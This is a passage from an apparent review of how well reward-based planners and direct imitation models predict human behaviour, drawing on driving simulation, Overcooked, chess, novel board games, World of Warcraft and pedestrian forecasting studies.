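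The inferred preferences also depended on the planner. With inferred levels, the merging driver appeared to balance progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort. Under the one-level method, both appeared to care about safety and comfort. Under the third method, the driver in the lane appeared to care mostly about safety or mostly about progress, depending on where the fitting started. Tian and colleagues find their own result plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others.

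This is a real-data version of the junction penalty: the drivers and features are the same, but the drivers' apparent preferences differ. It supports the view that a poor likelihood can be a sign of a distorted reward. But the study includes no direct model, so it doesn't show how much of a likelihood gap would have remained after the planner was improved.

### The Waymo challenge and its realism score

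The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition for models of real traffic. As *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the task, an entry receives a map and about a second of recorded traffic, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users. The official ranking uses a realism score, which Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write out in full. It covers features of motion such as speed and acceleration, features of interaction such as the distance to other cars, and features of the map such as the distance to the road's edge. Each feature's range has 20 bins, and the 32 simulations give a probability P for each bin. Then

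realism = Σ (weight of feature) × exp(average of log P(bin the real car was in)),

with the average taken over road users and time steps.

The exponent is a mean log-likelihood, so the score is related to the log score, but it treats features and time steps as independent and pools the time steps. Suppose a real driver waits at a junction for four seconds and then drives for four, and the only feature is whether the car is moving. A simulator that reproduces this exactly in all 32 runs has half its time steps in each bin, so P is 0.5 throughout and the score is 0.5 rather than 1, even though the copy is perfect. A simulator in which the car drives first and then waits also gets 0.5. A log score on the actions would be perfect for the first simulator and minus infinity for the second. Other features, such as the distance to other cars, would probably lower the second simulator's score.

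The realism score also penalizes a single bad feature less than the log score on recorded states does, since a feature can lower the realism score by at most its weight. But unlike the log score, the realism score measures what happens after the simulator makes a mistake.

These are the five highest scores that Ahmadi and colleagues give for the challenge's private test set, with the 2025 weights.

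| Model | Training | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok | Imitation | 0.7861 |
| SMART with CAT-K | Imitation, then more imitation on its own simulated trips | 0.7856 |
| UniMM | Imitation | 0.7839 |
| SMART (RLFTSim's starting point) | Imitation | 0.7824 |

All five began as direct models. The leading one, RLFTSim, is trained with a reward, but that reward is the competition's own realism score, which does not measure what drivers want. At prediction time, the network outputs the next movement without using the reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* belongs to the same family. Its reward threshold of 0.77 is close to the scores in the table, which suggests that it also trains on the realism score. RLFTSim leads TrajTok by 0.0006, and the standard error of such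 scores on the validation set is about 0.0003, so their order may not reflect a real difference.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tried rewards closer to what drivers might care about. Fine-tuning SMART, already a good imitator, to avoid collisions and stay on the road slightly lowered its realism score on the validation set, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. That reward is sensible but incomplete. Training on the realism score itself raised the score to 0.7830. Every version of fine-tuning increased the displacement error, including one that trained directly on displacement. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the realism score is only a proxy and that its recent plateau may partly reflect faults in the score.

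### Starting from a reward and adding people

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) wrote the reward by hand: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. They trained a policy to maximize this reward in simulation against copies of itself, for the equivalent of about 63 years. In a second version, they also fitted a behavior cloning policy to 30 minutes of human driving and penalized the self-play policy for departing from it.

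| Model | Human driving data | Realism | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Reward plus cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The collision rates come from tests in which the policy controls one car and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The best imitator of human driving therefore caused more than twice as many collisions as the version with 30 minutes of data. (The realism scores come from a different evaluation than the leaderboard's, where SMART with CAT-K got 0.7856.)

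The reward-only policy mostly failed as a model of people because it drove too fast. It finished an episode in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the version with human data. It was 13.33 meters from the real driver's position along the direction of travel but only 2.39 meters to the side. Discounting makes later reward count for less, so arriving sooner always gives a higher return, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that people want to arrive on time without driving as fast as possible. Thirty minutes of human data cut the error along the road to 5.56 meters. More data didn't raise the realism score any further.

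This result counts against a hand-written reward but shouldn't be counted against IRL, which might have learned a preference for moderate speed from the same half hour. The comparison also gives the self-play policies some advantage, because they receive the destination from the recording, while SMART in its standard form has no such input. The recorded cars can't react, so a low collision rate with them is only indirect evidence about driving among people.

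### A robot that has to merge

The choice between the two kinds of model is more direct for a robot that must plan around a person. Swamy and colleagues simulated a three-lane road where two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. The robot car starts in the middle lane, in front of a human driver. It can merge left ahead of the human, who will slow down to make room, or let the human pass and merge behind. Merging ahead earns the robot more reward, but it will try this only if its model predicts that the human will give way.

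The "human" is a program that is given the robot's plan and plans five steps ahead. Its reward depends on distance from the robot, position in the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The reward-based model uses the same features and planner, so IRL only needs to find the weights. The black box is a neural network with three layers of 128 units, which predicts the human's actions from the recent history, the current positions and the robot's plan. With either model, the robot uses the predictions to plan its own route. Swamy and colleagues measured the reward the robot earned and reported no held-out likelihood for either model.

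Both models were first trained only on data from a human driving alone. With this data, the robot using the reward-based model already merged ahead of the human. The fitted reward put some weight on avoiding collisions, so planning with it predicted that the human would brake for a merging car. The black-box model's training data had no examples of a human reacting to another driver, so it predicted almost no reaction, and the robot using it waited.

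More data helped the black box only if they were of the right kind. Swamy and colleagues tried three kinds:

- They recorded the human near a robot driving at constant speed. The reward-based model improved with these data but the black box didn't, because the human reacts only mildly to such a robot.
- They let the robot collect data while planning with the black box. The robot expected no one to yield, so it never tried to merge ahead, and so never recorded anyone yielding.
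- They gave the black box data from a robot that planned with the true model of the human. This is an idealized case, since no real robot would have that model.

With the idealized data, the black box enabled the robot to earn as much as with the reward-based model, according to the paper's text, but it needed about ten times as many samples. (The caption of the corresponding figure says that the robot still waited for the human on average.)

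Held-out likelihood could easily miss this failure. A black box might predict new recordings of a human beside a constant-speed robot very well, since they resemble its training data. But the merge requires predicting a situation that isn't in that data. A planner can make that prediction from the collision weight, just as one penalty per minute applies to a road that no one has driven yet.

However, the reward-based model had a good deal of help, because it started with the assumptions that people care about collisions and respond to the robot's plan. Swamy and colleagues say that with a different starting point, and with data that showed no influence of the robot on the human, it would have looked the same as the black-box models. They also chose the task carefully. In an earlier version, the robot approached from behind to make the human move over, and most wrong predictions still led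 to the right plan.

### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human so that the reward-based model was wrong. Some changes affected planning. One driver couldn't see into blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and a third swerved away as soon as the robot angled toward the lane. Other changes affected the reward or the controls. One driver disliked having a car in a blind spot, another had half the usual limits on acceleration and turning, and an "aggressive" one wanted to stay in front of the robot. Another driver panicked and stopped when a car came too close behind.

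The robot again did better with the reward-based model when data were scarce. With more data, the black box caught up for most of these drivers but never overtook the reward-based model, even though Swamy and colleagues gave it the idealized data where they could. Its predictions improved, but the robot's planner looks only a few steps ahead and settles for a locally good plan, so better predictions did not give the robot an advantage. With the aggressive driver, the reward-based model predicted too much braking, which wrongly made merging ahead look good over the short horizon. The merge paid off later, so the robot would have earned less by following a more accurate model and not merging.

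Even with a perfect planner, a worse prediction can lead to a better decision, because the decision may depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose the robot's reward for merging is 1 if the human yields and −4 otherwise, and its reward for waiting is 0. Merging is then worthwhile if the human yields more than 80% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, a model that predicts 75% has a log score of −0.40 and makes the robot wait. A model that predicts 99.5% has a worse log score, −0.53, but correctly makes the robot merge. If the true figure were 70%, the same overconfident model would still make the robot merge, for an average reward of −0.5.

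The robot's reward in one task is weak evidence for a model of people, just as likelihood can be weak evidence of usefulness. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect black-box models to usually overtake reward-based ones given enough data from the right distribution, and they note that wrong predictions combined with a short horizon could lead to poor results in another environment.

The transfer test calls for the same caution. The robot used models fitted to the original human while driving with modified ones. The reward-based model did better with the slow, shortsighted, panicking and aggressive drivers, and with the one who had blind spots. Both models kept their performance with the driver who disliked cars in the blind spot and the one who swerved early. With the slow drivers, the robot earned more reward than with the original human, because it kept merging ahead and these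 drivers left it more room. The black box predicted poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

This test changed the driver, not the road. The aggressive driver has the opposite attitude to the robot, so the fitted reward is wrong about that driver by construction. The good result with that driver means that it was useful for this robot to assume "people make room for a merging car", even about someone who would rather not. It can't mean that an inferred reward carried over.

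Accuracy also matters more at some moments than at others. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated robot car several models of the human. The simplest assumes constant speed and direction. A better one has the human maximize a reward while ignoring the robot, and the most complex also accounts for the robot's influence. The robot switches to a more complex model when the estimated gain in its own reward exceeds a penalty for the extra computing time. It drove about as well as when it always used the best model, with much less computation. Likelihood averaged over a whole drive gives little weight to the few seconds in which the better model was worth the extra computation.

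### Models of people as training partners

A robot can also learn by practicing with simulated people, and the most realistic simulation may not train it best. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, using highway driving and a task in which a robot takes an object from a person's hand. For driving, they built eight models. Three combine traditional traffic rules with parameters fitted to highD, a set of recordings from German motorways. Three are neural networks that imitate the recorded drivers, and two accelerate and steer at random. The researchers trained a robot policy with each model as its partner, then tested every policy with versions of all eight models built from separate recordings.

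Jiang and colleagues also scored each model for its similarity to human data and checked whether the best-scoring model was a good partner. They measured this by regret, which is 0 if the best-scoring model is the one whose policy did best and 1 if it is the one whose policy did worst. One score compares the distributions of simple features, such as speed and acceleration, between simulated and real behavior. Averaged over features, its regret was 0.00 in driving and 1.00 in the handover task. Another score, the Fréchet distance, is a common measure of how far generated data are from real data. Choosing by this distance also gave the worst partner in the handover task every time, while its regret in driving ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 depending on how they encoded the trajectories.

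Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the models were scored. On the averaged feature comparison, cars that accelerated at random were closer to real drivers (0.05, where lower is better) than any of the three rule-based models (0.23 to 0.31), even though the random cars crashed in 91% of cases and the rule-based ones almost never did. The best-scoring network, at 0.03, crashed in 63% of cases. Jiang and colleagues didn't include a log score on the drivers' actions, which would be a different and stricter test.

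Their other result doesn't depend on any similarity score. When the test partner was a rule-based model called IDM, the policy that had practiced with IDM earned 26.9. Policies that had practiced with either of the other two rule-based models, or with any of the three networks, earned more. Practicing with the same kind of driver the robot would later meet was therefore not the best preparation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic partners teach a robot to cope with difficult situations, up to a point, since the policies that practiced with random cars did poorly.

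The overall ranking may exaggerate this advantage. It averages over eight test partners, five of which are networks or random cars whose counterparts in training crashed in at least 45% of cases. A policy trained with reckless partners is well prepared for these. None of the eight models has an inferred reward, so the study provides evidence on whether realistic models are useful, but not on whether reward-based models are more useful. All its test partners were simulated, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, so neither study shows which model would help a robot most among real drivers.

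## Games in which the reward is known and the reward-based model still loses

The rules of a game define its goal, so researchers can give the planner the reward directly instead of inferring it. If the planner still assigns lower likelihood to held-out human trajectories than a direct behavior model does, errors in reward inference can't be the cause. The reward could still be wrong, but only if the players wanted something other than the score.

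### Three kitchens in Overcooked

In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen and earn a joint score by delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of pairs of people playing in three layouts, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At every time step, a player takes one of six actions, such as moving one square, using an object or staying put. Each model had to predict the player's next action at every step. Laidlaw and Dragan measured the predictions by cross-entropy, the negative held-out log-likelihood per decision.

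Two of the models use the game's points as their reward and no human data. One is a self-play policy, trained to score as many points as possible with a copy of itself, and the other is the soft-optimal policy for the same reward. Neither predicted people's actions better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. A behavior cloning network with two layers of 64 units, trained on other people's games, did far better.

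The Boltzmann policy distribution also assumes that people play for points, and that each person settles on a whole policy and keeps to it. It initially favors policies that score well and do nearly the same thing each time they return to a state. A kitchen has too many states to list every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training objective combined points with variety among the policies.

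They then drew 50,000 policies from this network, let each play a game, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these simulated games from the game so far. When the transformer is given the opening of a real game, it predicts as if the player were one of the simulated ones. It never trains on human play and learns about a player only from that player's actions in the current game, which lasts about three minutes. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of the cloned policy.

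In each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who returns to the same state several times and repeats the same poor choice. The soft-optimal policy keeps predicting a better action, while the policy distribution adjusts to the player's habit. This fits their explanation that people deviate from the best policy in consistent ways.

Habits probably aren't the whole explanation, however. The cloned policy's network in this experiment receives only features of the current state, so it can't learn a particular player's habits. Yet it predicted at least as well as the model that can. It must have used regularities that players share, which the soft-optimal policy also missed.

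An experiment with simulated people also suggests that memory is useful for more than revealing habits. The people walk back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples, and some choose a side at random on every trip. The policy distribution predicted even the random choosers better than the soft-optimal policy did. It learned from their earlier steps that they never turned back halfway, while the soft-optimal policy always assigned some probability to turning back.

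### Standing still

In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan identify one regularity that players share: most of the recorded actions are "stay". This matters a great deal for the log score, which splits into two parts whenever a player does something:

log P(action) = log P(not staying) + log P(this action, given not staying).

The first part concerns timing, and the second concerns the player's goal. When a player stays, only the timing part affects the score. The table compares three imaginary models by mean log score (higher is better), assuming that players stay 60% of the time and use the remaining five actions equally often.

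| Model | All actions | Without "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each of the six actions the same probability | −1.79 | −1.61 |
| Knows only that players stay 60% of the time | −1.32 | −1.61 |
| Predicts "stay" 5% of the time, and otherwise gives the correct action 70% | −1.96 | −0.36 |

The third model represents the game most accurately but has the worst overall score, while the best score belongs to the second, which contains no information about cooking. A planner that is never idle could resemble the third model, and so predict no better than random guessing even if it represented people's aims fairly well.

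Laidlaw and Dragan checked this by dropping every time step at which the player stayed and removing "stay" from the models' predictions. The soft-optimal policy then predicted better, but the cloned policy and the policy distribution still beat it. The soft-optimal policy was therefore worse at predicting both when people act and which actions they choose.

Much of the staying may reflect how fast people can press keys. A three-minute game has around 1,200 time steps, or one every 0.15 seconds, so someone who pressed a key three times a second would stay on more than half of the time steps. The planner has no such limit, so it models every pause as a decision. IRL run on these recordings with the same planner might well fit a reward that includes a bonus for standing still, which would be the same kind of mistake as the junction penalty.

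The noise level may also have hurt the soft-optimal policy. Laidlaw and Dragan used the highest level at which the policy could still score points and didn't tune it to human play. With unlimited noise, a soft-optimal policy chooses at random, so one with a well-fitted noise level should do no worse than random guessing and might do clearly better. The result is strong evidence against this planner at this noise level, but weaker evidence about what the best soft-optimal model could achieve.

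### What the reward contributes

The appendix also tests the reward directly. Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the procedure with policies drawn at random, without regard to points, and trained a transformer on the games these policies played. With "stay" actions excluded, this model predicted poorly. Its overall cross-entropy and accuracy were close to those of the cloned policy and the policy distribution, but largely because it predicted "stay" over and over, so these scores are weak evidence against the reward.

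This comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than a comparison with behavior cloning does, because the two models differ in little else. Knowing the points helps predict where people go and what they pick up, but it helps much less in predicting when they act. A related test started with an untrained cloning network and updated it after each of the player's actions. Like the policy distribution, this network had no earlier human data, and it generally predicted worse than the policy distribution did. So the reward partly made up for the lack of data from other people's games, which ordinary cloning learns from.

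On the remaining actions, the policy distribution had about the same cross-entropy as the cloned policy but slightly lower accuracy. Laidlaw and Dragan think this could explain why the policy distribution was not always better than the cloned policy for training a robot partner. They trained partners to cooperate with each model of people, then paired them with a policy cloned from held-out human games. Partners trained with the soft-optimal policy tended to do badly. Those trained with the policy distribution did consistently better, and almost as well as those trained with a cloned policy. The test may have favored partners trained with a cloned policy, because it also used a cloned policy in place of a human.

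These results also weaken the argument that a failed choice model makes reward inference impossible. The soft-optimal policy failed, but the policy distribution used the same reward and nearly matched cloning. Laidlaw and Dragan note that the policy distribution could be inverted to infer rewards from behavior, but they leave this to future work.

### Chess players and engines that play to win

Chess provides much more data. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tests how well chess engines predict people's moves in games from the website Lichess. Stockfish, a traditional engine, searches through continuations and evaluates the resulting positions with rules human experts developed. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Both choose moves to win, so they are planners with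 the official reward, and at full strength their skill is superhuman.

The direct model, Maia, uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learns to predict the next move in human games. There are nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the average on Lichess is about 1500), each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Maia receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and outputs the move a person is most likely to play, without searching.

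The test sets contain about 500,000 positions for each of the nine rating levels. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left. The table gives each model's highest accuracy at any rating level.

| Model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 deep | 35.4% |
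| Stockfish, 15 deep | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia did worst when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. It still predicted 46% of moves correctly, as good as the best result from either engine.

Accuracy ignores the probabilities a model gives to other moves, which is usually a drawback but helps show why the engines lost here. Their top-ranked moves often differed from the ones people played. Adding soft-optimal noise to an engine's evaluations would change its probabilities but not its top-ranked move, so no noise level could have raised these percentages.

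Shortening the planner's horizon does not fix its predictions, even if ordinary players don't look far ahead. Stockfish predicted people best at depth 15, and worse at depth 5 than at depth 1. All its versions predicted strong players better than weak ones, but the strongest version was still the best at predicting beginners. Websites limit an engine's search depth to give weaker players a chance. This makes the engine lose about as often as a weaker person does, but it doesn't make the engine play that person's moves.

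Even so, the reward predicts a lot. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. On games between 1900-rated players, the strongest Leela was right 46.0% of the time and Maia 52.9%. On the completeness measure that Fudenberg and colleagues proposed, with Maia as the estimate of the best achievable, Leela reaches

(46.0 − 3.3) / (52.9 − 3.3) = 86%.

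Leela was not trained on human games, while that version of Maia was trained on 12 million. This result differs greatly from the Overcooked result, where planners with the right reward did no better than chance. The figure would be lower with a better direct model, and it might differ under a log score, which can't be computed for the engines.

Maia's advantage was about as large when one move was clearly best as when several were equally good. Maia was also better at predicting serious mistakes. A planner that plays to win isn't designed to predict a move that loses the game, but a network trained on human games can learn which mistakes look natural to people.

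Giving Maia the previous moves raised its accuracy by about three percentage points. A perfect player would need almost nothing from them, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. They may still help predict a person's move, for example by revealing a plan the player has already begun. This is another regularity that a standard planner would ignore even with the correct reward.

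### Later direct models, and search added back

Researchers have since built several direct models that use Maia as a benchmark. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions. Its main aims are higher accuracy and consistent predictions across skill levels, including for games between players of unequal strength. To control for the additional data, the researchers also trained a version only on the original Maia's data.

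*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which learns from the full sequence of moves and also models how long people think and when they resign. The paper compares the move predictions of Allie's learned policy with those of the Maia version closest to the players' rating. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explicitly represents the thought processes behind players' decisions. The 25% improvement claimed in its title is relative to Maia. If that result holds up, it would illustrate that a black-box model's score is only a lower bound on how predictable human moves are.

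To test whether planning for the reward adds anything once a model has learned from human games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia search ahead before choosing a move. Ten rounds of search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rounds made no difference. This seems to show that planning makes a good model of human play worse, and it is cleaner evidence than the comparison with Leela because the network was the same with and without search.

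Jacob and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). In chess and Go, they combined search with a policy trained to imitate people, and penalized the search for moving too far from that policy. This predicted human moves more accurately than the imitation policy alone, and played better. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, a related method predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did, and played much better.

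The basic idea is easiest to see for a single decision. Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation policy gives to a move, and Q(a) the move's value according to the search. The policy that maximizes expected value, minus λ times its divergence from τ, is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

A very large λ gives the imitation policy, and a λ close to zero gives the move with the highest value.

Suppose the imitation policy gives 45% to a natural-looking move, 40% to a second move, and 15% to the rest. Search assigns the second move a value 0.2 higher than all the others. With λ = 0.5, the second move rises to 50% and the natural-looking one falls to 38%, which would improve the predictions if players notice the difference about half the time. With λ = 0.05, the second move gets 97%, which would fit grandmasters but very few other players. Search can therefore help or hurt prediction depending on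 how much weight it gets, which may be why the two studies disagree.

The formula's right-hand side is the exponential of log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ, so π is soft-optimal for a reward that includes the logarithm of a direct model. A reward of log τ alone would explain nothing about behavior, but here the official reward can improve the prediction. If the combination predicts better than τ, people respond to the value of winning in ways that the imitation policy failed to learn. The gain measures the reward's contribution, although a larger network or more games might have taught the imitation policy the same thing.

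### People playing a game for the first time

The chess players had usually played many games before. Novices should be a better test of simple planning because they have no experience to draw on. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 302 people to play tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variants of it. In most variants, players try to get a certain number of pieces in a row, but the board and rules differ. For instance, only diagonal lines count in one variant, and the first player to complete a line loses in another. Each person played six of the games, once each, and earned a 50-cent bonus for every win.

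Their main model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It gives each possible move the value

2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1−ξ),

where n₁ is the length of the player's own line after the move, n₂ is the length of the opponent's line that the move blocks, and ξ is the distance from the center of the board. Small adjustments make winning more important than blocking. If four in a row wins, the first term is 32 for a winning move and 8 for a move that extends a line to three, while the second term is 16 for a move that stops the opponent from winning. The model then chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of the value.

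A second model, the Expert Gamer, uses the same components but evaluates the whole board and searches about five moves ahead. It is based on a model that other researchers fitted to experienced players of one four-in-a-row game. In simulated play, it examined about 31,000 positions per move, compared with 57 for the Intuitive Gamer. A third model moves at random.

Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer's mean log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the Expert Gamer's and 0.68 higher than random play's, so it gave a typical human move about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did. The Expert Gamer's log-likelihood was therefore only 0.17 per move higher than random play's, even though it had the right goal and was a much better player.

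A second group of 314 people watched videos of these games and indicated where they thought the player should move next. The Intuitive Gamer again came closest to their answers. The Expert Gamer did worse than a model that gave every legal move equal probability.

In the new games, unlike in chess, a shorter horizon improved the planner. This is probably because many chess players have learned from experience to recognize good moves that would otherwise require a deep search. The shallow model's advantage was clearest in the early and middle stages of the new games. Deeper versions did about as well near the end, when fewer moves remain and looking ahead is easier. The Intuitive Gamer was also less successful in tic-tac-toe, which most people know, and in games where completing a line loses.

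The size of the Expert Gamer's loss depends partly on how the researchers handled noise. Both planners used the same noise level, but the Expert Gamer assigns much larger values, up to 1,000 for a certain win, which makes its predictions far more confident. Collins and colleagues limited the penalty for confident mistakes by mixing every model with random play in various proportions. With half random moves, for example, no model can score more than 0.69 per move below random play. The main comparison doesn't fit a separate noise level for each planner, so some of the 0.51 gap may come from overconfidence rather than depth.

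Another analysis reduces this worry. Collins and colleagues varied the noise level and estimated the mixture of the three models that best described the moves in each game. The Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture in 32 of the 41 games and for 243 of the 302 players.

It is debatable whether the Intuitive Gamer counts as a reward-based model. It derives its values from the rules and assumes that both players pursue their goals, but it does not compute where a move eventually leads. One could also describe it as a direct model with three features chosen by reasoning about the game. Its success did depend on the players' goals, because removing the term for the player's own lines or the term for blocking made the predictions much worse. It had no advantage from data, since the researchers set all three weights to one instead of fitting them to the moves.

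The main comparison doesn't include a neural network trained on players' moves, so it can't show how large a likelihood gap would remain. But every planner received the correct goal, and changing only how people are assumed to plan raised the probability assigned to their moves from barely above chance to roughly twice chance. A researcher who used the Expert Gamer as the planner for IRL would have been left with a lot of unexplained behavior, and might have attributed it to strange preferences.

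### Whether players want something else

Even when players are paid for winning, they may also care about enjoyment, at least when deciding whether to keep playing. In the same experiment, players could offer a draw, which ended the game at once if the opponent agreed. Opponents rejected 59 of the 142 offers. They tended to play on when they stood to gain more from continuing, but also when other people had rated the game as more fun. Some were willing to continue a fun game even when the expected bonus was slightly too small to justify the time.

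Online role-playing games are a better place to look for other motives, since many have no final victory. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) uses records of over 70,000 World of Warcraft players on one server over three years. The data show which zone of the game world each player is in every ten minutes. An action is a choice to stay in the zone or move to another. The number of options depends on the player's level and can reach a hundred or more.

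Wang and colleagues built a reward from five motives taken from survey research on players:

- advancement, or how fast the player gains levels
- competition, or visits to areas where people fight each other
- relationship, or time spent in the same guild (a lasting group of players)
- teamwork, or visits to zones that involve group play
- escapism, or long and frequent sessions

For each motive, a neural network was trained to estimate the total future reward of every action if that motive were the only one. The motives were then weighted to make the players' actual choices look as close to optimal as possible. For the whole population, the weights were 40% for advancement, 21% for relationship, 16% for teamwork, 12% for escapism and 10% for competition.

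| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five motives | 56.5% |
| All five, with slightly altered weights | 52.5% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
| All five, with a linear model instead of the neural network | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation (a support vector machine) | 31.0% |

The gain of 10.6 percentage points over advancement alone supports the objection, because both models plan in the same way and differ only in their reward. A researcher who assumed that everyone wants to gain levels would have blamed the planner for errors that came from the reward.

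The table also contains a weak comparison, in which a reward-based model beats a direct one by a wide margin. The reward-based model uses a deep network, while the direct model is a support vector machine, an older and usually less flexible kind of classifier. When Wang and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear model, accuracy fell below that of direct imitation. The advantage may therefore come from the network and have little to do with the reward. A fair test would train a similar network to predict the next zone directly.

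The paper also describes no separate test set, so the accuracies may partly reflect a good fit to the training data. Overfitting is a bigger concern for the large networks than for the five weights, which could hardly overfit records from so many players. The paper also lacks a baseline that always predicts staying in the same zone. In Overcooked, a model that mostly predicted "stay" looked very good until the researchers removed those actions, and something similar could happen here.

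The weights are hard to interpret as preferences because the method assumes that players do what best serves their motives, a problem that Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. If someone spends hundreds of hours on solo quests without gaining levels quickly, the method can't distinguish enjoying the quests from not knowing a faster way to advance. Adding motives can make such mistakes look like preferences, just as a flexible reward can compensate for errors in a road map. In chess, one could explain a lost queen by adding a preference for losing queens, but the player more plausibly overlooked something.

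In November 2008, partway through the three years, an expansion raised the highest level from 70 to 80, and the estimated weight on advancement rose sharply. Players' motivation may not have changed, although Wang and colleagues interpret the rise that way. A player who was already at level 70 had no way to advance before the expansion, so her choices could not have shown how much she cared about advancing. If she wanted the same things all along, a model with the right weights on players' motives and a good planner would have predicted the rush to level 80 without any change in those weights.

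## When reward structure transfers better

The World of Warcraft expansion changed which actions players could take, and modeling a reward is supposed to help with this kind of change. A road closure is a simpler case because we can calculate exactly how it changes each kind of model's predictions.

Drivers travel from O to D. Half go through A and half through B. From A, 90% take link 1 to D and 10% take link 2, while B leads straight to D, so the three routes carry 45%, 5% and 50% of the trips. A cloned policy π reproduces these percentages, and so does a soft-optimal policy with the reward log π. The two models therefore give these trips the same likelihood.

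Now the city closes link 1, and a researcher masks it in both models. The cloned policy still sends half of all drivers to A, because the choice at O has not changed, and then sends them all down link 2. The planner works backwards from D, so the closure lowers the value of A from zero to log 0.1 = −2.30. Going to A is now worth −0.69 − 2.30 = −3.00, compared with −0.69 for going to B, so the planner sends only 0.05/0.55 = 9.1% of drivers to A. This is equivalent to removing the closed route and rescaling the probabilities of the other two to sum to one.

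The difference here comes entirely from the planner, because log π contains no information that the cloned policy lacks. A planner with a discount factor of zero would use the same reward and still send half of the drivers to A. A cloned policy that takes the shortest distance to the destination as an input, as Zhao and Liang's did, could also respond to the closure if someone recalculated that distance.

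Whether 9.1% is a good prediction depends on what drivers know. If they have all heard about the closure and replan as the model assumes, the cloned policy's log-likelihood is 0.39 nats per trip lower than the planner's. If they find out only when they reach A, half of them still go there, as the cloned policy predicts, and the planner's log-likelihood is 0.55 nats per trip lower than the cloned policy's. The first morning of an unannounced closure would probably be closer to the second case.

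The prediction also depends on the noise, even among models that fit the old trips equally well. Suppose choices at A are half as noisy as choices at O, as the nested recursive logit allows. Some reward will still reproduce the old shares of 45%, 5% and 50%, but the 90-to-10 split at A now reflects a smaller difference in value between the two links. Losing link 1 therefore lowers the value of A less, and 24% of drivers still go there. With even less noise at A, the prediction approaches the cloned policy's 50%.

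A reward that works after a road closure may still be useless for another destination. Suppose a third road leads from A to a hospital. Nobody driving to D takes it, so log π gives it a reward of minus infinity, and a planner with this reward would never send anyone to the hospital. A reward of −0.5 per minute avoids this problem because it depends on the road's travel time.

### Pedestrians in changed surroundings

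Describing places by their features also lets a reward transfer to a new environment. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) modeled people walking so that a robot could balance its travel time against getting in their way. Their method learns a cost for features of the environment. If, for example, the cost is higher near obstacles and someone moves a table, the high cost moves with the table and the planner predicts that people will walk around its new position. Ziebart and colleagues therefore say that the model generalizes to physical changes in a room and to entirely different environments.

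A reward-based model should transfer to a new place if its features capture what people respond to. A direct model can use features too, so the useful comparison is how well each model predicts behavior in the new place when both have the same information.

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, evaluated a reward-based model of pedestrians on four tasks, including transfer. They used 92 videos, 56 from one scene and 36 from another, of people approaching a car, leaving a car or walking through. Image-recognition software labeled the surroundings with nine categories, such as grass, sidewalk and car. The reward is a weighted sum of features, most of them based on how likely each category is at a location and how far away it is. They scored held-out paths by log-likelihood divided by path length.

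Kitani and colleagues compared their reward-based model with two direct ones. The first counts how often people at each location moved in each direction. These counts are useless in another scene, and the paper notes that even in the original scene the model degenerates into a random walk if there are too few trajectories. The second predicts the next step from the features of neighboring locations, so one could apply it to any scene, but it doesn't look further ahead.

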